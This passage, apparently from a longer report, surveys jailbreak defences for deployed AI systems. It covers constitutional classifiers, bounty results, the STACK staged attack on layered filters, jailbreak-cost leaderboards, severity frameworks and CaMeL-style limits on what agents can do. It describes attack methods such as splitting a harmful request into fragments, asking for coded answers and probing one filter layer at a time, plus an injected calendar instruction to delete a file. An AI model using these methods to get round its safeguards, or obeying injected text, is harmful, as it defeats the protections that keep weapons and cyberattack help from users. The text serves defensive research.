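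IHO's success against GLM-5.3-Flash shows that reasoning before answering is not enough by itself to stop attacks, though the researchers had set the model to think only briefly. A fair test would attack the same model at several reasoning lengths and let the attacker adapt to each. It would also compare the costs to both sides, because the developer pays for longer reasoning on every request, while an attacker may be able to reuse one successful prompt.

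## Filters and layered safeguards in deployed systems

A company that runs a model as a service can put filters, also called classifiers, around it. An input classifier checks the user's prompt and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, describe such a system with two scores and two thresholds. Write q for the prompt, m(q) for the model's answer, f for each classifier's score and t for its threshold. The user receives m(q) only if

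f(input)(q) < t(input) and f(output)(m(q)) < t(output)

An attack on the model alone only has to make it comply. An attack on the whole system must also get the prompt past the input classifier and get an answer that is still useful to the attacker past the output classifier. Meeting one of these requirements can make another harder to meet. A heavily disguised request may pass the input classifier, but the model may then misinterpret it. A suffix found by GCG may make the model comply, but it doesn't disguise the harmful answer from the output classifier.

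### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of such filters. In Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describes what to block and what to allow. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of household chemicals but not advice on acquiring restricted ones. The team turned the rules into classifiers as follows:

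1. A model without safety training wrote requests covering every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each.
2. The team varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
3. A model that had descriptions of known jailbreaks wrote new attacks.
4. The team added large sets of harmless text and fine-tuned language models to tell the two kinds apart.

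To cover a new danger, the team can edit the rules and generate the training data again.

The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as an estimate passes the threshold. A single high estimate is therefore enough to ruin a harmless answer. To prepare the classifier for this, training gradually switches to scoring each point in the text by the highest estimate so far:

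score after T tokens = max over t ≤ T of p(t)

Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report contained more than five.

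The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others collected points by producing very long answers. One report appeared to answer all ten questions, but it relied on a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have obtained the answers. This is a good reason to test the whole deployed system as well as its parts.

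The classifiers in this test were too strict to deploy, because they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The team built a more practical version from a smaller model, with rules covering only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the team tested this version only on a fixed set of attempts, which it had assembled by combining known techniques. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the stricter version.

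The team also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different parts of the system. The model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. On these prompts, at least, the filters reduced harmful answers far more than safety training did. Even the model without safety training had a low rate because participants had often softened their questions to get past the filters.

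### The second version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design in further testing. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text and had the model put them together. Others had the model answer in coded or metaphorical language, which the output classifier couldn't always interpret because it had no access to the prompt.

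These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions. Under two attacks of this kind it scored 32.3% and 49%, a jailbreak tax of 56% and 34% by the formula given earlier. The gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

The team replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. This used about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce computation, they added a lightweight classifier that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the lightweight classifier only sends exchanges for a second check and never refuses them.

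In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's own activations. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs very little extra work. In the paper's example with Google's open Gemma models, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two:

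final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Detectors that read activations did badly in the adaptive tests described earlier, but the attackers in those tests could compute gradients through the model, which Anthropic's customers can't do.

Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. The paper defines a high-risk vulnerability as a jailbreak that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail the unguarded model gives.

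| System | Computation, relative to the older pair | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

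The savings in computation are large and easy to measure. The improvement in robustness is less certain because there were so few successes. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This assumes the vulnerabilities are independent, which they may not be. The team also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

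The refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 per million requests, comes from a month in which the final system scored real traffic. Some of the refused requests may have been real attacks, so the share of harmless requests refused could be lower.

### Attacking one layer at a time

Layered defences are much weaker if an attacker can work on each layer separately. Suppose there are three independent layers, and one random change in 1,000 gets past each of them. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs a billion attempts on average to find a prompt that passes all three. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt, and can combine the solutions, needs only about 3,000, because the attempts needed for each layer are added instead of multiplied.

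McKenzie and colleagues built a test system by protecting an open model, Qwen3-14B, with input and output classifiers. They made the classifiers by giving a smaller Google model a few examples of what to block. The strict thresholds favoured the defender but made the system refuse 15% of harmless requests, more than most companies would accept. Their test set, ClearHarm, contains requests with no plausible innocent use. PAP, an existing attack that rewrites requests with persuasion techniques, never succeeded on these requests.

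Their own attack, STACK (short for "staged attack"), finds a way past each component in turn and combines the results in one prompt. It succeeded on 71% of the requests. The attacker could not see any component's weights or scores, but could tell which component had blocked an attempt. McKenzie and colleagues note that the programming interface for Claude Opus 4 gave outsiders the same information.

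A company could return the same message whichever layer blocks a request. That would make the search harder, but it might not be enough. In another test, the team had no earlier contact with the target and developed prompts on a substitute system instead. When sent to the target, these prompts succeeded 33% of the time.

The 71% figure shows that a system can hold ordinary attacks to a 0% success rate and still fail most of the time against an attack designed for layered defences. McKenzie and colleagues criticise the human testing of the first Constitutional Classifiers on the same grounds. They accept it as a guide to attackers of low or medium skill but argue that a time-limited exercise could "severely overestimate system security". The 71% figure is not an estimate for Anthropic's filters, which went through far more training than the filters that produced it.

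Anthropic's later experience supports them. In the bounty programme, nobody found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in detail, despite 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The main evidence for the final version is another bounty programme, with 1,736 hours of testing. The two-stage system passed a similar test and was still broken, so this result can't rule out a similar break.

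Bounties still give some idea of how much work an attack takes. The finders of the four universal jailbreaks for the older pair reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

### A proof that some prompt always works

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make the AI system disregard them. He published a proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports.

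The proof builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that any finite, consistent set of axioms rich enough to cover arithmetic leaves some true statements that cannot be proved from them. Adding one of these statements as an axiom leaves others unprovable. Vassilev treats guardrails as a system of the same kind. People can express a harmful intention in unlimited ways, and some wording will always fall outside the rules, however many a company adds.

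The argument has to assume more than a finite list of rules, because a program that refuses every request has only one rule and no prompt can get around it. The result can therefore only apply to systems that answer open-ended requests in ordinary language, where the rules need interpretation. This is a reasonable assumption because it describes every commercial chatbot, but the result doesn't rule out defences that limit how open-ended the requests can be.

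The proof also gives no method for finding the prompt and no estimate of how long a search would take. Some string of characters will open any password-protected account, but a long random password is still secure because guessing it would take too long. The proof is consistent with filters that are secure in this practical sense and with filters that can be broken within minutes. Vassilev likewise wants companies to make new jailbreaks cost more to find than attackers can afford, which requires measuring that cost.

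### Measuring the cost of a break

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, published such measurements in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include fictional framings, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text, and they can be combined into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. The team tried 1,500 on each model, of which 1,000 were random combinations and 500 came from an experienced red-teamer.

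The researchers tested each jailbreak on up to 360 harmful requests, split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Testing every jailbreak on every request would have been too expensive, so they began with small samples and dropped the jailbreaks that did badly. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

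| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The idea behind the cost is simple:

cost of finding one = cost of testing one candidate / share of candidates that work

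About one in 16 random candidates worked on Grok, so a cost of $58 works out to a little under $4 per candidate. For Gemini, the figures are one in 56 and about $5. These estimates are rough because the full calculation also corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate each other.

The formula gives no estimate when every candidate fails. After 1,000 failures, the true share of working candidates could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence). The team uses this kind of statistical limit to estimate the least a search would probably cost, so the figures for Claude and GPT are minimums. A longer run of failed tests would raise them even if the models stayed the same.

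The cost also depends on the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that its figures assume someone using FAR.AI's own tools with little effort, and that they measure difficulty rather than market price. An expert would do much better. Of the expert's jailbreaks, 77% were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6% and 2% of the random ones, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to either model. Even without an expert, an attacker interested only in cyberattacks would need about $24 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok.

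The automated checks probably made all four models look somewhat safer than they are. A response counted as a success only if three checks agreed. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the checks wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes, but they missed 23.6% of real successes. If that miss rate applied to every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the checks missed 33% of real successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would average 67%. The miss rate may be lower for very effective jailbreaks, because their answers are more clearly successes.

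Neither the count nor the cost includes harmless requests that a model refuses. This omission matters for Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic says it set a wider "safety margin" for the model's cybersecurity classifiers than for earlier models. The classifiers block requests that don't look very clearly safe, including many that the company would prefer to allow. This margin may explain part of Fable 5's good result, but a company that serves security professionals might not accept blocking so much harmless work.

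### What stronger attackers found

FAR.AI used only static attacks, because running an adaptive search across so many requests would cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive searches can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any domain for GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6 Sol, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute built one in six hours. According to The Decoder, that jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks.

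The two results are compatible because FAR.AI sent prepared prompts in a plain chat, while the institute's experts could study the system and change their approach as they went. The systems may also have differed, since OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the institute's test. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $3,000, well below the $14,000 minimum that FAR.AI calculated for the two strongest models. Cost estimates therefore depend heavily on the kind of search used.

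Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the accounts are second-hand. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by someone who worked on the leaderboard research, says that a universal jailbreak got Sol to help with cyberattacks. Callahan's *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* says that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even if these accounts are right, they don't contradict FAR.AI's result of zero, which covers only 1,500 fixed combinations.

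A jailbroken Sol would also be more useful to an attacker than a jailbroken GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that in the institute's capability tests, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real one, and the attacker already had a foothold in it.

### Patching after a break

A company that runs its own model can block a jailbreak soon after learning of it, without waiting for the next model. It can retrain a classifier on examples of the attack or, with Anthropic's method, edit the constitution and generate new training data. Vassilev recommends constant testing for new jailbreaks, regular updates to the filters, and plans for limiting the damage when an attack gets through.

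Patches against well-known prompts seem to work to some extent. Timm and colleagues rewrote published jailbreaks before using them because they expected companies to have already blocked the exact wording. But the techniques still worked on Grok and Gemini after the rewriting, so a patch that recognises only one prompt gives little protection.

A new model version can also improve in only one area. Of the expert's jailbreaks, ten were universal in biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks was about the same or higher for Grok 4.5.

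Rapid patching helps most when jailbreaks take long to find and the company notices them quickly. If a new one takes 30 hours of skilled work and stops working the next day, few attackers will find it worthwhile. An attacker who needs answers for only one afternoon may be finished before anyone notices, and one who keeps the method private may never trigger a patch. Anthropic now invites researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which helps it learn of some sooner. Patching doesn't work for a model with published weights, because users can keep running the old version.

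Patches also need testing. After the UK institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, it could not verify how well OpenAI's final set of changes worked. Rerunning the original jailbreak would only be a static test, because that attack was not adapted to the new filter.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A company that receives many jailbreak reports has to decide which to fix first, and a jailbreak's success rate doesn't measure how much harm it could do. The question became political on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced the next day, the company said the government had cited national security but given no specific details of its concern. AI Frontiers attributes the order to an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

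After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft 0-to-4 scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar framework in late 2026. It scores four factors from 0 to 3, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes:

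- **Capability gain:** what the attacker can do that other available tools don't already allow. A score of 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as one without safeguards.
- **Capability scope:** how widely the jailbreak applies. One that works for a single action or target scores 0, and one that works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack scores 3.
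- **Ease of deployment:** how easily someone can use it.
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily someone else can find it.

Capability gain matters most and limits how high or low the overall rating can go. The Forum calls the framework a first version and asked for comments until December 21, 2026, so companies may still change how it works.

In both systems, a jailbreak's rating can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score 0.

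Other companies' weak safeguards can lower a rating for the same reason. If an attacker can get equivalent help from a different model for $58, a jailbreak of a well-protected model adds nothing new. Such a rating is a sensible guide to what to repair first, but a poor measure of how well a company's own filters work. Strong safeguards also count for less in the rating when an attacker can go elsewhere, a problem that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* raises about the industry as a whole.

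### Limiting what an agent can do

Filters are meant to recognise bad prompts or answers. Against prompt injection, a company can instead restrict what the agent can do, so that safety depends less on recognising the attack.

Some injections succeed against even the best models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest rate of any model. They compromised the most vulnerable model, an open one from Nvidia, 94.3% of the time. Fifteen attacks is a small number, so a persistent attacker would probably do better against both.

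CaMeL, the plan-then-execute design mentioned earlier, separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the actions to take. A second model reads emails, calendar entries and web pages, but it can't take actions and can only return information. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks each action against fixed rules. For example, a rule might allow text from a private document to be sent only to people who already have access to it.

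In the earlier example of a calendar entry containing an instruction for an assistant to delete a file, the program has a step that changes the meeting's time but none that deletes anything. The injection may completely mislead the model that reads the calendar, but that model can't delete the file. This protection doesn't depend on the model following a rule, so Vassilev's proof doesn't rule it out.

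The injection could still supply a false meeting time, and the program would use it unless a rule caught the error. The agent also completes fewer tasks with CaMeL, as the earlier figures show.

Companies can apply the same principle less strictly. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft recommends assuming that an attacker might manipulate any model, and therefore restricting its access to sensitive data and limiting what it can do. Kumari adds that a person should approve sensitive actions. Approval works only if that person can see what is wrong, which is difficult with details such as a false meeting time that looks much like a real one.

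None of these limits stops an ordinary jailbreak. CaMeL treats only the user's request as trusted, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. If the harm is in the text of an answer, there may be no action to block, so the company has to rely on the model's training and its filters.
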